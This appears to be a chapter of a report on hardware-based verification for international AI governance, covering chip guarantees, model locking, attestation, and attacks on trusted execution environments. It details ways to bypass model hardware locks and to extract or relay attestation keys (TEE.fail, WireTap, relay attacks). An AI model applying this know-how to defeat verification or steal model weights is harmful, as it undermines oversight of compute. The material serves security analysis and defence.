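A licence that only counts operations cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden work. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, are meant to enforce more detailed rules. The proposal would place a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The processor would examine data passing in and out of the chip and block work that breaks a rule. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties could agree on new rules later without replacing the hardware.

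One possible rule would limit how many chips can work together, since training a large model requires fast connections among many of them. A processor that controlled those connections could block a 1,001st chip from joining a cluster limited to 1,000. This would hinder large training runs while leaving small jobs alone. But it would not reveal whether a permitted group of chips was being used to write code for a customer or to plan a cyberattack.

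Baker and colleagues cite FlexHEG as an example of a device that monitors traffic between chips. They think some versions could be added to existing machines, while the strongest would require new hardware around the chip. Rival states could examine the device together before installing it, so they wouldn't need to trust the AI chip's own security features.

The difficult step is deciding from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with designing and manufacturing the devices. Any figure for the cost per chip would therefore be a guess. They expect that operators could get around chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

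### Locking a model to a kind of chip

A developer can also restrict the model instead of the chip. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests ways to make a model useless, or at least slow, on unapproved hardware.

Their *soft locks* take advantage of the shortcuts that people use to run models cheaply, such as deleting some of the weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits. Clifford and colleagues trained a model to work well at an approved setting and badly at an unapproved one. For pruning levels p₁ (approved) and p₂ (unapproved), the training minimised

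E(p₁) + λ(ε − E(p₂))²

where E is the model's error, ε is a high target error and λ sets how much the second part counts. The first part keeps the error low at p₁, and the second pushes it up to ε at p₂.

Locking a model to an approved setting often worked on small models. The image classifier ResNet18 scored 93% on a standard ten-category test at its approved setting. Pruning a quarter of its weights lowered its score to 10%, the same as guessing. Locks based on the number of bits were less consistent. Switching from one 8-bit format to another lowered accuracy by only 6 percentage points, and the lock had already lowered the approved model's accuracy by 41 points.

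An attacker has several ways around a soft lock:

- **Emulation:** Slower hardware can imitate the approved operations. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this took about twice as long.
- **Retraining:** For models locked against 50% pruning, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. Models locked against 5% or 25% pruning did not fully recover.
- **Noise:** Small random changes to the weights recovered much of the accuracy in some set-ups and almost none in others.

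A soft lock could discourage casual copying, but a state that had stolen a valuable model would probably accept running it at half speed.

*Hard locks* scramble the weights with a key derived from the hardware. One version measures how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The result has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so an attacker can try them all. Clifford and colleagues measured the time needed for each guess on their small classifier with three ways of scrambling the weights:

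| Method | Time per guess | Time to try every 20-bit key on one CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption (AES) | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 days |
| AES, with wrong keys producing plausible weights | 1.3 seconds | 16 days |
| Shuffling the weights | 2.7 seconds | 33 days |

With 1,000 CPUs, even the slowest search would take about 47 minutes. A large model would take longer to crack with the second or third method, because the attacker has to run the model after each guess to see if it works.

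The attacker may not need to guess, because different products built on the same GPU design had the same clock fingerprint in the experiment. If a developer locks a model to the H100 this way, any H100 can unlock it, including a smuggled one. Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to approved hardware, which is reasonable for a leaked model but not when the attacker is a country that already has the chips.

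A physical unclonable function could identify an individual chip. Earlier measurements of memory in NVIDIA GPUs found more than 256 bits of variation, far too much to guess. But the chip has to unscramble a model's weights before using them, and an attacker who controls the machine might copy the unscrambled weights from memory. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

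Hard locks add little computation, since the chip unscrambles the weights only when it loads the model. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds for a classifier with about 11 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion, a 30-billion-parameter model would need 14 minutes to two hours on one CPU, although better code and more processors would reduce this. Maintenance could cause more trouble. One fingerprint, based on small rounding errors, changed with the version of the AI software, so a routine update could lock out a legitimate user.

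### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that OPAQUE released in 2026, uses attestation instead of a fingerprint. The developer encrypts the weights and gives them to a customer, but the decryption key stays with a server called a key broker. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the customer's machine gets the key:

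1. The workload asks the broker for a nonce.
2. The CPU, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produce attestations that tie the nonce to the workload's measurement and to a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures and nonce, and whether anyone has revoked the hardware's certificates.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can open it.

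The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. But a workload that is already running has the weights in memory, so withdrawal may not take effect until the workload next has to request the key.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors, but the public tests don't show this. All 91 checks use synthetic certificates, and none verifies a GPU's cryptographic evidence. The demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. The tests can show that the code follows the standard, but a developer would have to test the machine separately. The standard is still a developer preview, and its broker cannot distinguish genuine hardware from an attacker who has extracted the hardware's key.

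For a developer that wants to sell a valuable model to customers abroad, this is more practical than waiting for new chips, because recent processors and GPUs already support attestation. The broker could also check each GPU's identity against a register and refuse any that were smuggled. Without this check, a smuggled GPU would pass attestation, because its certificate remains valid until NVIDIA revokes it.

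The refusal would apply only to that model, though. The same GPU could still run any model whose weights are public, or train a new one. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of capable models, so a smuggler's customers could use those without contacting a key broker.

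## Attacks that extract or borrow a chip's key

Every signature in sealed computation depends on a key inside a chip. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who gets hold of that key can in principle sign a valid report for any software without having the chip.

Suppose the Lisbon company's host has copied the attestation key of one Intel processor. The host writes an ordinary program that runs outside any seal, gives it a new key pair, and uses the stolen key to sign a TDX quote that ties the key pair to the approved embassy. The company encrypts its prompt to the false embassy, so the host can read the prompt and buy "hello" from a competitor. The program then signs both statements, which contain the nonce 80,417, the hash of "hello" and whatever times, region and chip number the host chooses. The company accepts the certificate because its chain ends at Intel's root key and the measurements match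 the published ones.

### An adversary that owns the machine

Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to resist software attacks, such as those by an intruder who has taken over the operating system. Cameras and locked cages help keep that intruder away from the hardware.

In sealed computation the adversary may be the host, which owns the server and can open it in private. The host can practise for months and ruin a few processors. It needs to succeed only once, because a copied key works on any computer. It could buy one server for its key and leave the production servers untouched, so an inspector who opened those would find no sign of tampering. Under a treaty, the inspected state may also have had the machines for years before the first inspection. Gloria Z considers key extraction relatively easy in that setting.

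Some blockchain services already face this problem. Anyone whose machine passes attestation can join them, so the TEE has to restrain the machine's own operator. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) chose several of these services as targets for an attack called TEE.fail, which they summarize in *Poster*.

### Three attacks on server memory

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor, and the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

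Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say it behaves normally at start-up and passes all trust checks. Measured boot therefore does not detect the device. Later it redirects protected memory addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an old copy.

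WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel says attackers can use either method to target SGX attestation keys.

Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which the newer servers with TDX use.

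| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Physical access | About $50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX), with DDR4 | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
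| TEE.fail | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon (SGX and TDX) and AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP), with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | An Intel certification key; signing keys from programs inside TEEs |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes press coverage that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. The attacker must control the kernel, which protects a server against a visiting technician but not against a host that installed the operating system.

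Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated test instruments. The old price would not have deterred a state or a smuggler with servers worth millions, but now hobbyists can afford the attack too.

The researchers extracted an Intel key that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX quotes. The machine was fully up to date and had the highest trust status in Intel's attestation scheme. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

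On AMD's processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running in a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's attestation key. They did this despite a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. An embassy keeps its signing key in the same kind of memory, so an attacker could forge that embassy's statements without learning the chip's key.

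The attack on Secret Network, the blockchain project with the SGX sealing documentation, did not involve Intel's attestation keys either. All the network's validators share one master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained it using a key taken from one node's enclave, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A consortium for sealed computation should therefore give each embassy its own keys.

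### Borrowing a genuine GPU's signature

None of the three attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. A data-centre GPU such as the H100 has its memory inside the chip's package, where this kind of interposer would not fit.

Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's attestation by combining forged TDX evidence with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They ran a notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's checks. This is a relay attack, in which an attacker uses a genuine chip's report to make an unprotected machine appear genuine.

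The weakness is in the link between the CPU's evidence and the GPU's. Asad and Grunseid describe the usual check as a TDX quote together with a separate NVIDIA report. In simplified form, the verifier receives

Q = Sign_CPU(m, K, n) and G = Sign_GPU(d, f, n)

where m is the measurement of the embassy, K is the embassy's public key, d is the GPU's identifier, f is its firmware measurements and n is the nonce. The same nonce appears in both, but G contains nothing about the CPU, the virtual machine or K. The approved embassy's check on its own GPU has to supply the connection, and a host with a stolen CPU key can write the approved m without running that embassy.

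Placing G inside Q doesn't help, because the same host composes Q. Putting a hash of K in the nonce doesn't help either, since the GPU signs whatever nonce it receives.

A host can also attempt a relay without a stolen key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mix-and-match" attack on a customer who wants proof that a virtual machine is in a reputable data centre. The host runs the confidential virtual machine on its own premises and forwards requests for TPM evidence to a server in that data centre. Both chips are genuine but in different buildings. The host also has to make the two sets of measurements match, which a crude version of the attack fails to do.

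Servers with many GPUs also lack signed evidence of where their switches send traffic. NVIDIA's B300 servers can divide their GPUs among several customers, who then share the same switches under the host's management. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the TDX evidence, each GPU's confidential mode and the state of the links visible from the virtual machine. Attestation does not yet cover the program that configures the switches, its settings or the routing tables, so the verifier has to rely on the encryption of the links.

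### Damage to the four claims

Bricman does not work through what happens if a key leaks. The table shows which of the protocol's four claims would still hold after a leak, assuming the user's prompt is secret and hard to predict.

| What the host controls | Time | Region | Chip | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU attestation key | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One GPU identity key | Holds | Holds for the CPU, fails for the GPU | Fails | Fails for work on the GPU |
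| The embassy's software | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

With a CPU key, the host can run a fake embassy outside any TEE. This program can sign a certificate with any time it chooses, answer location pings from a machine far from the chip, present a borrowed GPU report and make up readings for the capability meters. A randomness beacon and an independent timestamp would still limit when the certificate could have been signed, and a user with a secret prompt could date the work by their own clock.

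One stolen CPU key could support certificates for thousands of GPUs. A regulator that kept the CPU's certificate for each session might notice if, for example, forty different GPUs were attached to one CPU in a server that holds eight. The regulator would miss this if it relied on a service that checks the certificate and passes on only the result.

A stolen GPU key does less damage. The approved embassy still runs in a real TEE, so its times are correct and the prompt stays secret until sealing. But the embassy can't distinguish G-5521 from another device that holds G-5521's key. The host could attach a device that poses as the GPU, sends the prompt abroad and returns the answer. The work would still happen between sealing and unsealing, and the pings would still locate the CPU correctly. The embassy's network controls wouldn't detect the leak, because the embassy normally exchanges data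 with its GPU.

Copying G-5521's key would affect only certificates that name G-5521. If two servers claimed to have G-5521 inside separate seals at the same moment, an inspector would know that at least one was using a copied key. Once NVIDIA revoked the chip's certificate, verifiers that check for revocation would reject both.

If the workload breaks out of its container and takes over the embassy, the chips' keys remain safe, but all four claims fail on that machine because the host can sign with the embassy's key. Every other host running the same version has the same flaw, so their certificates are doubtful too. Recovery is relatively easy because nobody has to replace a chip. The developers publish a corrected embassy, verifiers reject the old measurements, and each machine creates new keys.

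Restoring trust in older certificates is harder, because a host that steals a key in December can use it to sign a certificate dated June. An independent timestamp from June would show that a particular certificate already existed then, but the verifier would also need to know that the theft came later, and often only the thief knows that.

### The manufacturers' position

Intel says that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

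This is a reasonable choice for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest administrator, but it suits sealed computation poorly because people with physical access to the hardware may be working for the party under suspicion.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it places outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes that the company released as an additional layer of defence in November and December 2025 for several generations of its server processors.

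### Firmware updates and a key for each version

Updates work well against flaws in software. For example, a weakness in how AMD processors checked microcode (the lowest layer of updatable processor code) could have let an administrator load a malicious version. AMD issued an update, and a confidential virtual machine can check in its attestation report that the update is installed. The verifier must then require a minimum version and trust the version number in the report.

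AMD protects that number by giving each firmware version its own key. The chip starts with a secret seed, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware with security version 8 receives a value based on s₈. It can compute s₇, but it can't compute s₉, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. An attacker who breaks version 8 therefore cannot sign as version 9. (AMD repeats this process for several layers of firmware.)

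The scheme fails if someone learns the root seed, s₂₅₅. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to load older firmware, which is possible through a server's remote-management controller. With the seed, the attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaws used in the attack.

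Researchers had already obtained these keys in 2021 through a physical attack that disturbed the processor's voltage. Shen and Qin removed the need for physical access, so a host could obtain the keys from a rack of servers remotely.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage of the attack a legacy problem that AMD fixed in 2021 and says it doesn't work on newer firmware. Shen and Qin reported the second stage, which extracts the seed, in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the first stage, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

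That reply is adequate for a customer whose cloud company keeps its servers updated. But a dishonest host can load the old firmware, extract the seed, and then sign reports as if they came from the new firmware, so the version number in a report gives no protection. A verifier for sealed computation should reject Milan processors altogether. AMD's shared key for cloud companies doesn't solve the problem, because the same chip key protects it.

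Shen and Qin suggest that AMD could stop anyone from altering the fuses after manufacture and turn on error checks already in the design. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it isn't evidence that newer AMD processors have the same flaw. They also list other recent attacks on SEV-SNP that use software only, including StackWarp and Fabricked in 2026. A verifier that relies on updates has to follow this research closely and trust the manufacturer to respond quickly.

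### Stronger memory protection

No update will stop TEE.fail on existing Intel processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognize when it repeats. Server TEEs also cannot reliably detect when someone replaces encrypted data with an old copy.

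Intel's earlier SGX design for ordinary PCs had stronger protection, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Servers needed up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up some protection to support that much.

A processor could avoid both weaknesses by keeping a counter for each block of memory. It would increase the counter at every write and mix it into the encryption, so the same data would encrypt differently each time. It would also have to protect the counters, usually with a tree of hashes whose top value never leaves the processor. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. If each block needs 8 bytes for its counter and check value, the total is about 137 gigabytes, an eighth of the memory. A tree with eight branches at each node would have 12 levels, compared with 8 for 512 megabytes of memory. Reading one block could mean checking several others first, although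 a cache would avoid much of the extra work.

Manufacturers would have to build this protection into new processors. It would defend against interposers on the memory connection, but not against someone extracting a key from the fuses. Verifiers would still have to trust that the manufacturer built it correctly.

### Revocation

Once a manufacturer knows that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject the key. But a host that has extracted its own key has no reason to tell the manufacturer, and the machine in the TEE.fail experiment still had the highest trust status.

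The host also loses little when verifiers revoke a stolen key. If they take six months to notice each one, the host needs two spare processors a year. Revoking every processor of the affected models would stop this but also shut out honest hosts. Chuang and colleagues believe their results apply to nearly all server TEEs on the market.

Issuing new keys does not help while the host still has the machine. Intel's certification key depends on the processor's security version, so an update can replace it, but the host could then extract the replacement with the same interposer. A processor that a suspected cheat has held should therefore never rejoin the scheme, even after an update.

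### Proof of cloud

If manufacturers won't defend against physical attacks, verifiers can try to accept only machines that attackers can't physically reach. Rezabek and colleagues' version of this idea, *proof of cloud*, combines the TDX quote with evidence from a TPM that the data centre's owner has certified.

In the stricter version, a customer rents a whole physical server and installs its own software:

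1. As the server starts, Intel's measured-launch technology records the firmware, the kernel and the software that provides a virtual TPM.
2. The server's physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if those measurements are correct.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks the TDX quote, the TPM's statement and the provider's certificate, and confirms that the keys and measurements match.

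A host that forwards the TPM requests to another server should fail at step 4, because the TDX report contains the wrong key. Rezabek and colleagues implemented the design on Google's cloud and proved its security in a formal model. In a simpler version, the cloud company runs the virtual TPM itself, so the customer relies more on the company's honesty. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks some of the measurement registers the design needs.

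The proof assumes that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures, so it doesn't cover a host that already has a stolen CPU key. Such a host might rent a genuine cloud server to get the TPM evidence, then use the stolen key to forge a matching TDX quote. A list of approved processors would help. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific CPUs known to be in secure places, and report that several blockchain services are implementing such lists. A key stolen from a processor in the host's own workshop would then be useless, because that processor would not be on the list.

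Rezabek and colleagues focus on CPUs. For sealed computation, the register should also record which GPUs are in the same server as each CPU. The host would then need the key of the CPU installed beside G-5521 to borrow G-5521's signature. The data centre would have to update the register whenever it replaced a part.

All of this moves trust from the host to the owner of the building. The verifier must trust that the owner keeps intruders out, issues certificates only for its own machines and erases keys when a server leaves. It must also trust that nobody extracted a processor's key before delivery, which is a good reason to exclude second-hand processors. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

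That argument is convincing if the Lisbon company's host rents its machines from a large cloud provider with thousands of other customers. It fails if the host owns the data centre, because the certificate would come from the party under investigation. Under a treaty, a government might also order a cloud company to cooperate, and the company might fear the government more than the loss of foreign customers.

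### Tamper-evident enclosures

An enclosure around the hardware could protect the key even when the host owns the building. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that someone has opened it, and a *tamper-responding* one also erases the keys inside. Suppose an attack takes minutes and inspectors visit every 90 days. If they find a broken seal, the host may have had the key for almost three months, and they can no longer rely on any certificate the server issued in that time. If the enclosure erased the key as soon as someone opened it, the host could not copy it.

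Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers could build tamper-evident or tamper-proof measures into AI chips. The FlexHEG design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would protect the AI chip with an enclosure of this kind. For the present version of sealed computation, the enclosure would also have to cover the CPU and its memory modules, because the embassy runs on the CPU and the 2025 attacks reached those modules.

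Repairs would then become a problem. Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight, and technicians must open 1% of the servers each month to replace failed parts. Inspectors would have to supervise 125 openings a month, certify the repaired servers and install new seals. If the enclosure erases its keys when opened, each repaired server would also need new keys. An honest host might find the delays harder to accept than the cost of the enclosure.

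The verifier has to trust whoever designed, installed and inspected the enclosure. A seal that stops a curious technician may not stop a government laboratory with several samples to practise on. One way to test an enclosure would be to give samples to independent teams, offer a large reward to anyone who copies a key, and publish how long each attempt took and what it cost.

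## Trust in the chip's manufacturer

Even if a perfect enclosure kept every host away from the keys, the Lisbon company would still have to trust the companies that made chip G-5521 and the processor beside it. Those companies designed the circuits, installed the keys and signed the certificates. They could produce a false certificate without breaking into a chip, and a government might order them to do so.

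### What the verifier takes on trust

| Assumption | How it could fail | How a failure might show |
|---|---|---|
| The design has no backdoor | A hidden circuit exposes protected memory or signs false measurements | A reviewer finds it in the design, or someone catches it in use |
| The factory built that design | The factory, or someone who handles the chips later, changes the circuits | Someone takes a chip apart and compares it with the design |
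| Nobody copied the keys during installation | A worker or a programming machine keeps a list of them | Two devices use one identity at the same time |
| The certificate authority signs only for real chips | It certifies a key that belongs to an ordinary program | The certificate matches no chip in the production records |
| No government compels an exception | A secret order requires one of the failures above | An employee reveals the order |

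A *backdoor* is a hidden way past a chip's protections. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-made one. If a hidden circuit responds only to one particular 128-bit number, a tester checking a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Someone who knew the number could use the circuit to read the embassy's key, or to make the chip sign measurements of a program that isn't running.

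A designer could also weaken the random-number generator that produces the embassy's keys. If the generator chose each 256-bit key from only 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion, the keys would look random, but the designer could try every possibility in less than two weeks at a million guesses a second. A large register of public keys might reveal the weakness, because among 1.2 million keys there is an even chance that two are identical. The designer could avoid repeats by mixing each chip's serial number into its keys.

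NVIDIA relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips. A factory could change the circuits without telling NVIDIA, and so could someone who handles the chips on their way to the customer. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that H200s bound for China travel from Taiwan through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. The article contains no evidence of tampering there, but a Chinese customer can't rule it out from the shipping papers.

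*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes one protection for machines in transit. A machine doesn't start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This may stop a thief or a dishonest shipping company, but not the manufacturer.

Ruiloba Portilla also explains why attestation creates a problem that *secure boot* avoids. In secure boot, a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it. The chip needs only a public key for this, so there is no secret to copy. Attestation requires a private key, and whoever installs that key could keep a copy without leaving any trace on the chip. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 4 million GPUs would total 128 megabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

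The certificate authority is the part of the company that controls the root and intermediate keys. It could certify a key pair that somebody had made on a laptop, and the Lisbon company would see a chain that ended at the correct root. A public log of certificates would make this riskier for the authority. If verifiers rejected every certificate missing from the log, the authority would have to publish the false one. An auditor could then compare the log with production records and might find, for example, 1,000,020 certificates for 1,000,000 chips. The authority might still hide a few false certificates by assigning them to chips that had failed testing.

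The manufacturer can cheat through firmware too. NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware and publishes the list of approved hashes, so it could approve a special version with a hidden function. A GPU running that version would report its real hash and pass the check. Outsiders might notice an extra hash on the list, but without the source code they could not easily tell what the firmware did.

A government could order any of these exceptions and forbid the company to mention it. Baker and colleagues consider scenarios in which a state coordinates the chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users against the verifier. Every signature would be genuine, so evidence of cheating might have to come from people. Baker and colleagues survey options for checking a treaty, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, both of which could start with relatively little preparation.

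Proving that a chip has no backdoor is also much harder than proving that it has one. Harack and colleagues describe the same imbalance in treaty inspections, where a state can show what a declared team is doing but has great difficulty showing that no secret team exists.

### The argument about hardware auditability

Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 post on TEEs during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The post gives the author's own views. Gloria Z concludes that the biggest problem with TEEs in AI governance is *hardware auditability*, meaning outsiders' ability to check how a chip is designed and made.

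The purpose of a TEE is to avoid having to trust the machine's operator. For software, the developer can make this possible by publishing the source code and specifying every tool and library used in the build. Anyone can then rebuild the program and check that its hash matches the measurement in the attestation. Few developers of AI software do this, although they know how.

The measurement is only as reliable as the chip that recorded it. Customers cannot rebuild the chip on their own computers, and its design, supply chain and manufacturing are closed to them. An auditor might get access to the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Gloria Z argues that without auditability, TEEs have "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

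The second half of the post sorts the remaining problems by what stands in the way of solving them:

| Obstacle | Problems | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, but with known solutions | Software bugs, outdated versions, leaks through traffic patterns, settings missing from the measurement | Years of testing and repair, starting with the easiest attacks |
| Hard, and dependent on support from industry | Reproducible software builds, open chip designs, more transparent supply chains, slower but safer designs | Money, effort and companies willing to cooperate |
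| Hard, with no settled design | A limit on undeclared computing, trust in the vendors that create and certify keys | New research |

Gloria Z considers today's TEEs too vulnerable for a treaty but doesn't regard their many known flaws as a fundamental limit. That is reasonable for ordinary bugs. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology, and engineers can fix many such flaws. But Gloria Z also expects testing and transparency to reduce physical attacks, which seems too optimistic because Intel and AMD treat those attacks as out of scope.

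The classification also separates auditing a chip's design from auditing its keys. Companies could choose to publish their designs, so the obstacle there is mainly commercial. But a published design doesn't show who has copies of the keys, and Gloria Z calls trust in the vendors' keys the biggest open question. The one exception the post mentions is physical unclonable functions, although even with them the certificate authority could still certify a laptop as a genuine chip.

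Even if a chip were fully auditable, its host could hide computing by running a second, unmonitored confidential virtual machine next to the one it shows to inspectors. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the host hides 1% of that capacity, it can do 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, which would reach the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Auditability is probably the largest problem for a customer who wants to know where one answer came from, but an inspector looking for secret training may have more trouble accounting for all the chips.

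Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will pay for much of the work, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services based on TEEs. But these companies' customers mainly worry about a dishonest operator, and Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little by also protecting them against a state that can pressure the chip maker.

Chip makers' practices support that doubt. According to Baker and colleagues, companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for reports of even critical hardware flaws, and NVIDIA had no reward programme as of 2025. Most high-performance chips also lack a region used only for security, which would be simpler to protect and inspect; NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor that has other duties too.

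### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed for China after the US banned sales of its more advanced chips there. The US also restricted the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* reports that the regulator asked the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

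The regulator gave two grounds in its statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". The statement referred to serious security problems without describing any. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account reportedly linked to Chinese state television, went further and alleged that someone could shut down the H20 remotely through a hardware backdoor, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

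NVIDIA denied the allegation on the day of the summons, as Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* reports. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber, gave a longer answer in NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's GPUs do not have backdoors, kill switches or spyware and never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official.

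Reber's main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's access weakened users' confidence in it. Reber argues that a kill switch would likewise help hackers. He contrasts it with features such as "find my phone", which are optional software under the user's control.

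Neither side published technical evidence about the H20. The regulator's grounds suggest that Washington might want tracking and that NVIDIA could build it. Reber's argument gives NVIDIA a good reason to refuse to build it, but the company would deny a secret backdoor whether or not one existed. His post recommends "independent validation" of products but does not offer an independent examination of the H20.

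China could have examined H20s itself and settled the question by publishing any backdoor it found. No backdoor appears to have been made public by December 2026. This is only weak evidence that H20s don't have one, because an intelligence agency might prefer to keep such a discovery secret.

*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, August 2025) reported that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. The government had not published a finding about the chip. Discouraging its use would be a sensible precaution against a backdoor, but it would also help Chinese chip makers, so it doesn't show what the officials believed.

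Some buyers with military ties apparently still wanted NVIDIA's products. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies in NVIDIA's partner programme had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the US had blacklisted over their links to China's military. In some tenders, the buyers asked for NVIDIA chips or matching specifications, but the records don't show that every deal included NVIDIA chips or that any were delivered.

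As of December 2026, neither the government nor the company appears to have announced the outcome of the inquiry. The trade has since shifted to the H200, but sales have been limited. The Business Times reports that Beijing has been slow to approve purchases, and NVIDIA said in November that it had stopped shipping the chip to China (Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)).

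NVIDIA's distinction between hardware controls and optional software has also become less reassuring. Under its November requirement, foreign neoclouds can no longer decline to run Fleet Intelligence. The requirement isn't a backdoor, since NVIDIA announced it openly, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask what NVIDIA might require next.

American officials are also scrutinizing the ties between NVIDIA's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China, according to The Korea Times. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says that NPR has not independently verified the claims about him. The published allegations don't concern the design of the chips, but a verifier who relies on NVIDIA's keys also relies on the people who run the company.

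The H20 dispute is about a backdoor that would harm the chip's owner, but in sealed computation a verifier may fear one that helps the owner. If China inspected an American data centre full of NVIDIA GPUs, its inspectors would worry that NVIDIA might sign false reports for the host. If Americans inspected the same GPUs in China, they would have less reason to suspect NVIDIA of helping the host, but China would worry that the chips were spying on it. Sealed computation therefore needs a chip that the host is willing to use and whose certificate the verifier accepts.

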